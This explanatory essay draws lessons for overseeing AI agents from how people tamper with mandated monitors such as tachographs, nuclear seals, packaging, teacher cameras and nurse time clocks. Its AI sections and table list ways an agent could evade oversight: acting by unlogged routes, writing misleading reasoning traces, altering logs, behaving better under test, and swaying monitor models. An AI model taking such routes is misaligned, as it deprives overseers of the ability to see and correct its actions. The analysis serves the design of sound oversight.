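# Human tampering with monitoring devices and its lessons for overseeing AI agents

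## What monitors are for and how they are degraded

A mandated monitor is a device or record that a rule requires someone to keep so that others can check their conduct. Lorry drivers carry recorders that log their hours at the wheel. Power stations fit meters to their chimneys, restaurants write down the temperature of their fridges, and nuclear plants operate under cameras and seals that international inspectors install. These rules exist because the person who knows most about what happened often has a reason to distort the account. For the same reason, some people and firms interfere with the monitor, and economists, courts, regulators and security laboratories have studied that interference for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have a related problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little human involvement. People need some way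 to learn what the agents did.

Any mandated monitor involves three parties: the monitored party, whose conduct is in question; whoever runs the monitor, which includes installing, maintaining and reading it; and whoever acts on its output, by docking pay, issuing a fine or sending an inspector. In a restaurant these might be the cook, the manager who keeps the fridge log and the health inspector. The roles can overlap. A power company that reads its own chimney meter, for example, both runs the monitor and is monitored by it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring identifies problems but neither penalises nor prevents them, so even a flawless record changes very little if nobody acts on it.

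### Five ways a monitor stops informing

The simplest way for a monitor to fail is to record nothing. If a shop worker unplugs the camera over the till, there is no footage of that afternoon. The gap is hard to interpret because plugs also fall out by accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, addressed this problem in its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary*. A broken seal or an interruption in a plant's lighting can produce a "not acceptable" result, which requires follow-up even if the cause turns out to be innocent. This is a simple missing-data rule, meaning a rule set in advance for what to assume about a period without a valid record.

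A monitoring device that works properly still produces a false record if someone gives it false input. For example, an employee can swipe an absent colleague's card so that the time clock records the colleague as present. The nuclear equivalent is "borrowing", in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists simultaneous inspections of both plants as a countermeasure.

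Someone can also alter the record after the device has made it. For example, a restaurant manager might change a fridge reading from eleven degrees to four before the health inspector arrives. Records can also become false without being edited, as when a plant operator removes nuclear material but doesn't update the accounts. The IAEA holds that an inspector can discover this only by measuring the containers independently. A second reading is a measurement of this kind, made by an instrument or person outside the monitored party's control.

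Timing differs from other methods because nobody touches the monitor. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they know about and speed up once they have passed it, so accurate readings give a false impression of how they drive elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars also relied on timing, with software that recognised the official emissions test and lowered emissions during it. Making a camera's position or schedule unpredictable may help where making it sturdier would not. For this reason, IAEA inspectors carry out some inspections without notice and choose some dates at random.

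The last way to degrade a monitor is capture, in which the monitored party gains influence over those who run or read it. For example, a landlord hires the same safety inspector every year, and the inspector learns which reports bring repeat business. Capture can also occur without money, as when one Indian district used time clocks to monitor nurses and officials increasingly excused the nurses' absences. The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with the operators it inspects, and its 2022 glossary requires a written arrangement for this, including measures to keep the agency's activities and conclusions independent.

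Tampering here means deliberately stopping a monitor's output, making it false, or keeping it from being read. Degradation includes tampering as well as any loss of a monitor's value through accident or neglect.

### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and redundant monitors

Tamper-resistant design makes interference hard, while tamper-evident design makes it leave a trace that an inspector can find. A safe is tamper-resistant. The button on a jam-jar lid is tamper-evident, because it pops up when somebody opens the jar but doesn't prevent them from opening it.

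The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took sixteen years to replace the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", as its *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) recounts. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The agency then required "tamper-resistant" packages for most medicines on open sale, although the stated purpose was to give buyers visible evidence of a breach. Three more people died in 1986, and the agency tightened the rule for two-piece capsules in 1989. In 1991 two people died from poisoned Sudafed capsules, even though the packaging met the standard and the signs of tampering on it were, in the agency's words, "both numerous and conspicuous".

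The 1998 rule required manufacturers to seal each capsule and replaced "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident" on labels. The FDA reasoned that no package is impenetrable, that the old term suggested otherwise, and that buyers are protected by inspecting the package. Fourteen public comments on the proposal supported the new term but warned that it would work only alongside a campaign to teach people what to check. The Sudafed deaths support this warning, since signs of tampering protect buyers only if someone looks for them and knows what an intact package looks like.

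Tampering with an instrument that sends data may leave an electronic trace. In 2001 the IAEA defined tamper indication as physical evidence; by 2022 the definition covered "physical or electronic evidence" of unauthorised attempts to reach or change equipment or data. The 2022 glossary also describes authentication, which assures the inspector that a reading is genuine and comes from a particular instrument, and "state of health" data, which are regular reports on whether the equipment is working. If these reports stop arriving, someone can notice early enough to respond.

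Redundancy, meaning more than one monitor for the same conduct, is easy to overrate. Two identical cameras on one power line guard against a faulty lens, but a single blown fuse disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The IAEA therefore distinguishes duplicating a device, which improves reliability, from using a dual system, in which two functionally independent devices share no common way of failing or being tampered with. Its examples are two different types of seal, or seals together with surveillance. A dual system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data support the operator's declarations and neither shows signs of tampering. It also produces more false alarms, since either device can fail innocently. The agency cautions that an anomaly does not necessarily mean nuclear material is missing; inspectors resolve the question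 by measuring the material itself.

### The oversight channels of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools to act on its surroundings with limited human involvement. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They counted a product as an agent only if it operated with little oversight, broke broad objectives into smaller ones, changed things in its environment as well as talking about them, and coped with new and loosely specified tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool uses in a row without human direction. For example, a coding agent told to fix a fault might read the program, edit several files, run the tests and try again if they fail.

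An oversight channel is any way people learn what such an agent is doing. The action log is the channel most like the lorry driver's recorder. It lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the web pages it visited.

A reasoning trace is the text in which an AI model works through a task before it answers or acts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes training its models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Few mandated monitors for people offer anything comparable. A time clock, for example, records when workers arrive but not what they intend to do. However, the trace is weak as evidence in one respect, because the model being monitored writes it.

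People cannot read all this material, so companies use monitor models, which are AI models that read another model's actions or reasoning and flag problems. According to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran one for five months over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents at work. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were provoking bad behaviour on purpose, and no real conversation reached the highest level. These counts are hard to interpret alone, because a monitor that misses problems also produces few alerts. OpenAI had a partial check, in that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is reassuring about misconduct employees can notice, but it is little evidence about the rest. The system also reviews interactions only after they happen, so it can detect misconduct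 but not block it.

People review agents' actions both before and after they happen. Some agents stop for a person's approval before they edit a file or make a payment, and staff afterwards read the alerts that a monitor model passes on. Kolt doubts that human review can provide much oversight on its own, given how fast agents work and how many can run at once.

The remaining channel is the outside evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. In October Anthropic went further and gave METR staff employee-like access as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant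 to safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. The update adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

Many products offer much less. Using public information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30. Some of these companies may keep good internal records, but outsiders can't know whether they do.

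### The agent and the company

In AI, both the agent and the company that runs it are monitored parties. The company monitors its agents by storing the action logs, training the monitor model and paying the human reviewers. It also decides what an outside evaluator may see, so to regulators, evaluators and the public it is like the power company that reads its own meter. The five ways of degrading a monitor apply to both the agent and the company, though they look different in each case. The entries below are possibilities, and only observation can show which of them occur and how often.

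| Way | Agent as monitored party | Company as monitored party |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent acts by a route that no log covers | The company keeps no log, or shows it to no outsider |
| False input | The reasoning trace misrepresents why the agent acted | The company gives evaluators a different model from the one it uses |
| Altered record | The agent changes or deletes log entries | The company changes its logs before a human reviewer or evaluator sees them |
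| Timing | The agent behaves better in tests than in use | The company does its riskiest work outside the assessment period |
| Capture | The agent's output sways the monitor model or the human reviewer | The company gains a hold over evaluators through money or access |

Two episodes from 2026 show how a company can weaken a channel without clearly tampering with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not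 discuss. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning, but they can see where evidence is missing, much as tamper-evident packaging shows that it has been opened. If METR had not had the right to mention the redactions, the report would have looked complete.

In the other episode, OpenAI accidentally scored the reasoning traces of several models during reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. This could teach a model to write traces that score well whether or not they reflect the reasons for its actions. OpenAI found no clear decline in the traces' usefulness for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade the traces. If the damage had been larger, the lack of any intent to falsify the traces would not have helped the people reading them.

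### How far people are a guide to agents

There are serious reasons to doubt that evidence about nurses, lorry drivers and carmakers applies to software. Kolt observes that the economics and the law of delegation both developed around human beings. Fines and bonuses work through self-interest, which an AI agent may not have in any form that a fine could affect. He also argues that the trouble with AI agents is often competence, whereas with people it is motivation. An agent with nothing to hide may do harm because a task is unfamiliar. Using other AI systems to watch agents is the obvious way to keep up with their speed, but those monitors are open to the same risks as the agents. If a monitor and an agent come from the same model family, a single flaw may make both fail. This danger of common-cause failure is considerable, because nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues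 studied relied on only three families of models.

The comparison is still worth making because much of the human record concerns the monitor rather than the mind of whoever is being monitored. Whether a gap is visible, whether a second reading exists and whether one fault can disable two instruments all depend on how people have built and run the system, for an action log as for a chimney meter. The comparison is easier for the companies, which are organisations of people with revenue and competitors, so evidence about how firms treat inspectors applies to them fairly directly. Findings about penalties seem the least likely to carry over to agents. These are expectations, and tests and incident records from AI agents can overturn them.

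## What theory predicts about tampering, gaps and penalties

The economic theory of enforcement assumes that people weigh the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. The penalty deters them when its expected value is larger than the gain. A hypothetical haulage firm could earn an extra 30,000 by keeping its drivers on the road past their legal hours. If it faces a 50% chance of a 100,000 fine, the expected fine is 50,000, so the firm does better to obey.

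*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, reprinted from a 1968 article) gave this old idea its modern form. The model assumes that offenders respond to incentives, but not that they calculate quickly or know everything. Multiplying chance by penalty fits someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. Such a person sees no difference between a 10 per cent chance of losing 100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing a million. For someone who enjoys risk, raising the chance of detection deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, while the reverse is true for someone who dislikes risk. Becker cites early statistical work on seven serious crimes in US states in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which suggests that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

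Detection is expensive because it takes police, inspectors and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. For risk-neutral offenders, the model therefore implies an extreme policy of cutting the chance of detection close to zero and raising the fine to compensate, which saves the cost of enforcement. But anyone with access to the monitor can also affect the chance of detection, which the model assumes the authorities alone decide.

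### When tampering pays

A party that has decided to break a rule will also tamper with the monitor if

(p − p′)F > qT + c

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the violation without tampering, p′ is the lower chance with tampering, and F is the fine for the violation. The chance that they catch the tampering is q, the penalty for it is T, and c is the money and effort that tampering takes.

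Suppose tampering cuts the haulage firm's chance of being caught for a violation from 0.5 to 0.1. With a fine of 100,000, this saves the firm 0.4 × 100,000 = 40,000 on average. If tampering costs nothing and inspectors catch one tamperer in five, the penalty for tampering must reach 200,000 to cancel the saving, because 0.2 × 200,000 = 40,000. Doubling the fine for the violation doubles the saving to 80,000 and raises the break-even penalty for tampering to 400,000.

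A regulator who raises only the fine for the violation may therefore get more tampering. Suppose T is 250,000. At the original fine, a firm that openly breaks the hours rule expects to lose 50,000. A firm that also tampers expects to lose 60,000 (10,000 for the violation and 50,000 for the tampering), so violators don't tamper. If the fine doubles, the expected loss rises to 100,000 for an open violation but only 70,000 for a concealed one, so every firm that still breaks the rule has a reason to tamper. The higher fine does deter some firms, because the lowest expected loss from breaking the rule rises from 50,000 to 70,000. But this increase is 20,000 instead of the intended 50,000, and the regulator can no longer trust the records.

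Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, used a formal model to show that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can spend resources on lowering their chance of being fined. Tabbach (2010) replied that this conclusion holds only under certain conditions. On this view, concealment can even be useful, because its expense to the offender can replace a punishment like prison, which is expensive for everyone else. This reply concerns the total cost of enforcement and is less persuasive where people need the record itself, since an inspector who wants to know what happened gains nothing from a firm's heavy spending on hiding it.

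The inequality assumes that the firm can roughly estimate the probabilities, judges losses by their expected value and can pay whatever a court orders. It also assumes that discovering the tampering doesn't make the violation easier to detect, which often overstates what the tamperer saves. If a cut wire prompts inspectors to look harder at the drivers' hours, p′ rises and the saving shrinks. Whether AI models respond to expected penalties at all is a separate empirical question.

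### Penalties for tampering and their limits

Raising T, the obvious response, can deter the underlying violation only up to a point. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico points out in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that a penalty for concealment cannot make a violation costlier than it would be with no concealment, because the offender can always choose not to conceal. No tampering penalty can therefore raise the haulage firm's expected cost of breaking the hours rule above 50,000. A firm that would gain 60,000 still breaks the rule, but leaves the violation on the record.

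The article's main objection to relying on penalties is that a fine for a violation gives violators a reason to hide it, and a penalty for hiding it gives those who still hide it a reason to conceal that they did. In a fraud suit, for example, the investment bank Morgan Stanley stonewalled when a court ordered it to produce e-mails, then stonewalled again when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

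Setting the same penalty for every layer of concealment does not solve the problem. Sanchirico gives an example in which a flat fine for any act of concealment rises from $400,000 to $1 million, so each percentage point of risk costs $10,000 instead of $4,000. Suppose that spending $1,000 to cover up an earlier cover-up lowers the risk of punishment for the earlier one by two points but adds a one-point risk of punishment for the new one. The higher fine encourages the second cover-up because it raises the value of the risk reduction by $12,000 and the cost of the added risk by only $6,000.

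To discourage every layer of obstruction, penalties would have to rise from each layer to the next, but nobody can reliably tell the third layer from the second. In the US, the added penalties fell with each layer. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, an offender with no criminal record could expect about eighteen months for obstructing justice, about six more for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and effectively nothing more for any further layer.

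Sanchirico would keep penalties for cover-ups but rely more on procedures that make concealment less productive. Giving employees a reason to keep their own copies of documents, for example, makes shredding the firm's copies less useful. Such procedures must reduce what an offender gains from each extra hour spent on concealment, because a determined offender may respond to greater difficulty alone by trying harder.

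For the haulage firm, this means raising p′, the chance of detecting a concealed violation. If a toll-road camera run by someone else raises p′ from 0.1 to 0.4, tampering saves 10,000 instead of 40,000, and a penalty of 50,000 is enough to deter it. The saving falls whether or not anyone catches the tampering, so the firm has no new reason to hide it.

Some concealment also cannot be penalized, such as when a firm avoids creating evidence. The railway company Union Pacific, facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, instructed its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". According to *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, when the law can punish only some methods of concealment, deterring those methods does not necessarily reduce concealment overall or deter more of the underlying crimes. Mandating monitors helps because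 a missing record then becomes a breach in itself.

Limited liability also caps penalties, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. If the haulage firm is worth 120,000, it cannot pay a tampering penalty of 200,000. The most it can lose is 120,000, and a one-in-five chance of losing that much has an expected cost of 24,000, well under the 40,000 that tampering saves. The regulator could restore honest records by cutting the fine for the violation to 50,000, so that tampering saves only 20,000. But the expected cost of breaking the rule would then fall from 34,000 to 25,000, and more firms would break it.

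The problem is clearest when each penalty already equals everything the firm owns. If tampering is also free, the sums of money cancel out, and tampering pays roughly whenever p − p′ is larger than q. A bigger fine cannot change that, so the regulator has to catch more of the tampering or more of the violations it hides.

### What to assume about a gap

A rule for handling missing data affects how much an operator gains by not recording. In an invented example, a factory's meter should record its pollution for 100 days. The factory emits 10 units on 75 of those days and 30 on the other 25, so the true average is 15. If the operator switches the meter off on the 25 bad days and the regulator ignores the gaps, the reported average is 10. Filling each gap with the average of the recorded days looks more careful but also gives 10, so it still rewards the operator for the gaps. If the regulator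 instead enters 40 for each missing day, the average rises to 17.5, and the operator would have done better to leave the meter on and report 15.

The substitute value has to exceed whatever the operator is hiding. If the bad days ran at 60 units, the true average would be 22.5, and switching off the meter would again lower the reported average because each missing day would still count as 40. A very high value fixes this but penalizes honest operators whose meters break. A factory that emits 10 units every day reports 10.6 if a faulty cable loses two days of data, which is a small injustice. If it loses 25 days, it reports 17.5, more than the dirtier factory's true average. Regulators can tolerate the first result more easily than the second, so harsh substitute data makes most sense where equipment is reliable and repairs are quick. US power plants face a similar rule.

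A practical advantage of the rule over a tampering penalty is that nobody has to prove intent. Regulators only need to know which days are missing. Courts do something similar when they draw conclusions from missing evidence. After Morgan Stanley's first refusals, the judge shifted the burden of proof from the plaintiff to the bank. After more refusals, the judge told the jury to accept as fact that the bank had helped the fraud.

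Sanchirico notes that these court sanctions only raise the chance of the penalty for the underlying violation, which is a lighter punishment than imposing that penalty outright. Someone who expects to lose the case anyway therefore risks very little by destroying evidence. Substitute data can avoid this weakness if the regulator sets it above the worst plausible reading. But it has no effect on a meter that reports false numbers without gaps, and by penalizing gaps it may push operators towards false readings.

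### Two monitors that fail together

Common-cause failures can take away much of a second monitor's value. Suppose each of two monitors is out of action 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both are out 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a shared cause, both are out about 1 time in 900, roughly eleven times as often.

Engineers calculate the chance that both monitors fail as βr + (1 − β)r², where r is how often each monitor fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With r at 0.01 and β at 0.1, shared failures contribute 0.001 and coincidental ones add only 0.00009. A third monitor of the same kind barely helps, because it removes most of the coincidental failures but none of the shared ones, so the chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 1,000.

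In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, starting with a 1975 reactor safety study. Typical shared causes include the same design, the same installation and the same maintenance crew.

The formula treats failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate. Someone who wants to silence both monitors will look for whatever the two have in common, so a β estimated from ordinary breakdowns is likely to be too low. Giving the monitors separate suppliers, power and staff is therefore worth more against tampering than you would estimate from accident statistics.

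### Why checks should be unpredictable

Monitoring devices need checking, but inspectors have limited resources. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this problem, in which an inspector faces a party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. The inspector mainly wants to deter illegal activity. If deterrence fails, the aim is to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

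A hypothetical site gains 10,000 from a day's violation if no inspector comes. If one comes, the site loses the gain and pays a fine of 90,000. If the inspector visits only on Mondays, the site can comply on Mondays and violate on other days. An inspector who visits every day will find no violations, start to see the visits as a waste and stop making them, which makes violating profitable again. Every fixed plan has this kind of flaw, so the inspector does better to choose days at random.

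With a 10 per cent chance of a visit, violating brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 and an expected fine of 0.1 × 90,000 = 9,000. If the chance is even slightly higher, violating brings an expected loss every day, even though the inspector stays away on most days. In general, violating breaks even when the chance of a visit is g/(g + F), where g is the gain and F the fine.

The model also predicts, oddly, that raising the fine does not reduce violations. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 500 and prevents 10,000 of harm if the site is violating that day. An inspector who decides each morning whether to visit will be undecided when the chance of a violation is 5 per cent, because 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the site violates at that rate, whatever the fine. Raising the fine from 90,000 to 190,000 lets the inspector visit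 on 5 per cent of days instead of 10, but the site still violates on 5 per cent of days.

This result assumes that the inspector cannot commit to inspections in advance. An inspector who publicly commits to visiting on slightly more than 10 per cent of days, and keeps doing so when the site appears compliant, makes violation unprofitable throughout. This is a reason to fix the number of inspections by rule or budget and randomise only the dates.

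In some versions of the game, the inspector has a set number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the site's operators know that number, they can count the visits and safely break the rules after the last one. The inspector can prevent this by keeping the number secret. The simple game assumes that a visit always finds the violation and that nobody warns the operators beforehand. A single tip-off can undo the benefit of random dates.

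### How much should depend on a reading

People have more reason to falsify a reading when more money depends on it. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies contracts between two parties when one can falsify the result at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify sets the same payment for all low results. Above a certain point, the payment rises with the result, but by less than one unit for each unit the result increases.

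A gentle slope, where the amount owed rises slowly with the amount reported, reduces the incentive to under-report. For example, a tenant farmer who owes a landlord part of the harvest might hide a sack of grain and lose the equivalent of a third of it to trouble and spoilage. The farmer gains by hiding the sack if the landlord takes half of every sack reported, but not if the landlord takes a quarter. The landlord can therefore get an honest count by accepting the smaller share.

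Sharp penalty thresholds increase the incentive to tamper with individual readings. If a factory pays nothing at 99 units and a fine of 50,000 at 100, lowering a single reading by one unit can save it 50,000. If the charge rises gradually instead, the factory has much less to gain from altering any one reading.

The best contract overall may still tolerate some falsification, because eliminating all of it can cost more than it is worth. It would not tolerate falsification for a range of the highest results, however. All this assumes that whoever writes the contract knows how hard it is to falsify results. A regulator who overestimates how hard a meter is to tamper with will tie too much money to its readings.

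### When the monitor sides with the monitored

The analysis so far has assumed that the inspector is honest. The economist Jean Tirole analysed what happens when that assumption fails. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), published in a journal in 1986, describes three levels: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can. In its main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer samples them and reports the number of faults. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

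If the worker and the engineer cannot deal secretly, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But suppose the worker loses 100 for every reported fault and can do the engineer favours that the principal never sees. Leaving out a fault does not reduce the engineer's wage, so both gain if the worker does the engineer a favour worth less than 100 in return.

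Paying the engineer a bonus of 50 per reported fault does not prevent this, because the pair still gain 50 by keeping quiet. A bonus of 150 is worse, since the pair now profit from every fault and the worker has a reason to make bad parts. Under any scheme, the two will send the report that earns them the most combined. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless and the principal would not hire one.

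The conclusion is weaker if the principal can observe something else related to quality, such as customer complaints, and tie the engineer's pay to it as a second check on the engineer. The loss can also disappear if the engineer is risk-neutral and bears the full financial consequences of bad parts, since the engineer then has every reason to be strict with the worker. Few supervisors are indifferent to risk on that scale or could cover the losses.

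Tirole offers some evidence that such alliances exist outside the model. The sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, found that managers struggled to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers. The favours are seldom cash, and they depend on people knowing each other over time. This may explain why some governments have corps of civil servants who move between posts, and why firms bring in outside consultants. Impersonal rules appeal partly because they leave the person in the middle less discretion to trade for favours.

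Collusion can also begin before any monitoring takes place, when the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Cheap, reliable instruments should therefore help more against a supervisor who agrees not to look than against one who sees a problem and misreports it.

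## Field experiments with attendance devices and auditors

Economists have tested several of these ideas in India, with charities and state agencies willing to try new ways of monitoring. In each trial, workplaces were randomly assigned to get the new arrangement or not, so any later difference between the two groups was probably due to the arrangement. In most of the trials, the researchers also sent people on unannounced visits to check the official record.

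### Sealed cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, runs small village schools with one teacher and about 20 pupils each. If the teacher is absent, the school closes. In August 2003, a round of surprise visits found teachers absent 44% of the time, even though the charity scolded frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them.

The charity next tried cameras (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010, *Incentives Work*). It selected 120 schools, half of which would get a camera. Seven schools closed before the scheme began, leaving 57 with cameras and 56 without. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each school day, and the camera stamped each picture with the date and time. A day was valid only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

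Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000 rupees (about $23) a month. Those with cameras earned 500 rupees for the first ten valid days and 50 rupees for each further day, so monthly pay ranged from 500 to 1,300 rupees. Because each day after the tenth was worth the same, the pay rule had no sharp threshold to encourage tampering.

Heavy tape covered the camera's date and time buttons, and a seal would show whether anyone had tampered with them. Seva Mandir warned teachers that they would be fined for a broken seal. It changed the film and batteries at monthly staff meetings, where its staff could also check the seals. Nobody broke a seal, though one teacher used the camera for another purpose.

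If a camera stopped working, the teacher had to phone within 48 hours, and someone came to replace it. According to *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary by the nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, the teacher got credit for only the first day of the fault. A teacher who reported a real breakdown quickly therefore lost little pay, but a long gap without a working camera could cost 50 rupees a day.

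An independent team visited every school once a month without warning, and teachers knew that these visits did not affect their pay. Over 30 months, attendance was 79% in the camera schools and 58% in the comparison schools. More than a third of the teachers with cameras were present on at least 90% of school days, compared with only one teacher in the comparison schools.

The camera schools got both a monitor and a new pay rule, so comparing their attendance with that of other schools cannot separate the two effects. Duflo and colleagues therefore looked at teachers who had missed so many days that working the rest of the month could not raise their pay. These teachers came to work noticeably more once a new month began and each day could count toward their pay again. The cameras were in use throughout, which suggests that the pay rule caused the change. Their statistical model also suggests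 that the pay rule alone can explain the whole difference in attendance. Seva Mandir still needed the cameras, because it could not have paid by the day without a record it trusted.

The absence of broken seals is encouraging but hard to interpret. The seals may have deterred teachers from tampering, or teachers may have found it easier to turn up than to tamper. The scheme cost about $120 per teacher per year, roughly 40% of a teacher's salary. IPA cautions that the scheme was meant to study the effects of monitoring, and that cameras are not a ready-made solution to absenteeism.

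### Locked time clocks for nurses

In 2004 Seva Mandir began negotiating with the government over a similar scheme for nurses at small rural health centres in the same district. An earlier survey had found these centres closed 56% of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes how nurses had to sign a register fixed to the wall and stamp it three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. The machine sat in a locked case, and a password protected its settings.

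One trial used the clocks to monitor attendance on Mondays, when the district had ordered all nurses to be at their posts, at 33 of the 72 centres with a single nurse. The other trial covered 28 centres with two nurses. At 16 of them, the clocks monitored the second nurse, who was on a yearly contract, three days a week.

Seva Mandir collected the registers, but the government decided how to act on them. A nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence. A second such month would mean suspension. This rule has a sharp threshold, which the teachers' pay largely avoided. In a month with four monitored Mondays, a nurse who misses two loses nothing, while a nurse who misses three loses three days' pay. If a supervisor excuses one of those three absences, the nurse keeps all three days' pay.

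The clocks seemed to improve attendance at first. Between May and October 2006, unannounced visits to the one-nurse centres found 59% of nurses present on monitored days, compared with 30% at the comparison centres. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. The size of the early effect is uncertain because visits to the comparison centres began only in September, and few took place that month. The benefit lasted longer at the two-nurse centres, but it had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

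The absences in the official records gave little sign of this decline. In February 2006, the monitored nurses at two-nurse centres were present for the full day on about 50% of monitored days, absent on almost 20%, and officially excused on about 17%, with a "machine problem" recorded on about 3%. Over the following months, recorded presence fell but recorded absence did not rise, because more days were recorded as machine problems or as "exempt days", on which a nurse had permission to be elsewhere. The same thing happened at the one-nurse centres, even though the district had cleared Mondays of meetings and field visits. Exempt days counted as days worked, so very few nurses faced a penalty in the later months.

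Seva Mandir found a number of machines that someone had clearly broken on purpose, some apparently by throwing them at a wall. Nurses had told the charity they would do this. The lock and password made it hard to print a false time, but they did not prevent physical damage. When a machine broke, monitoring stopped until the nurse was at the centre to receive a working one, so a nurse could prolong the gap by staying away. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to hand in a broken machine at a nearby office and collect it within three days. Banerjee and colleagues say only that this might solve the problem.

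Officials at the larger health centre that supervised each nurse had to grant exempt days. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs showing the increase in these days. The officials refused to give the researchers a list of approved exemptions, but the researchers found that official meetings had not become more frequent. The growth was in reported field work, such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could check. Some excuses that the head of the district health administration had already ruled out also came back. The supervisors were either handing out excuses or accepting ones that the nurses made up, and in both cases the days were recorded as exempt.

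Banerjee and colleagues suggest a reason for the generous exemptions. The head of the district had proposed the penalties, so the health officials could hardly refuse them, but the officials also had to face the nurses' complaints. Exemptions let them comply on paper. Patients put little pressure on them, because few people used the centres. Even when the nurses' attendance was at its best, visitors to an open centre found fewer than one patient on average. The officials' leniency towards the nurses resembles the alliance between supervisor and worker in Tirole's model.

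### Comparing the cameras and the clocks

The two schemes ran in the same district with the same charity, and both used a device that was hard to falsify, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Teachers' cameras | Nurses' time clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Seva Mandir | The government |
| Cost of a missed day | 50 rupees, once the teacher has worked ten days | Nothing up to half of monitored days, then a day's pay for every absence |
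| Device protection | Taped buttons and a seal | Locked case and a password |
| Long equipment fault | Credit for the first day only | No monitoring until replacement |
| Who judged absences | Seva Mandir, by a fixed rule | Supervisors, who could grant exemptions |
| Attendance with and without the device | 79% and 58% over 30 months | 59% and 30% at first, then 43% and 43% (one-nurse centres) |

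This comparison is not randomised. Chance decided which teachers got cameras and which nurses got clocks, but not whether they worked for a charity or the government, or how lenient their supervisors were. The employer, the pay rule and the supervisors' discretion all differed between the two groups, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The teachers were also on short contracts, with many applicants waiting to replace them, which may have made them less able to resist. However, the second nurses were on yearly contracts too, and the clocks also stopped improving their attendance.

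The history of the nurses' scheme is more informative than the contrast with the teachers. The clocks kept the same locks and passwords, but they stopped raising attendance as they were out of action more often and supervisors excused absences more freely. Stronger hardware would have reduced the breakages but not the exemptions.

### Better data that officials did not use

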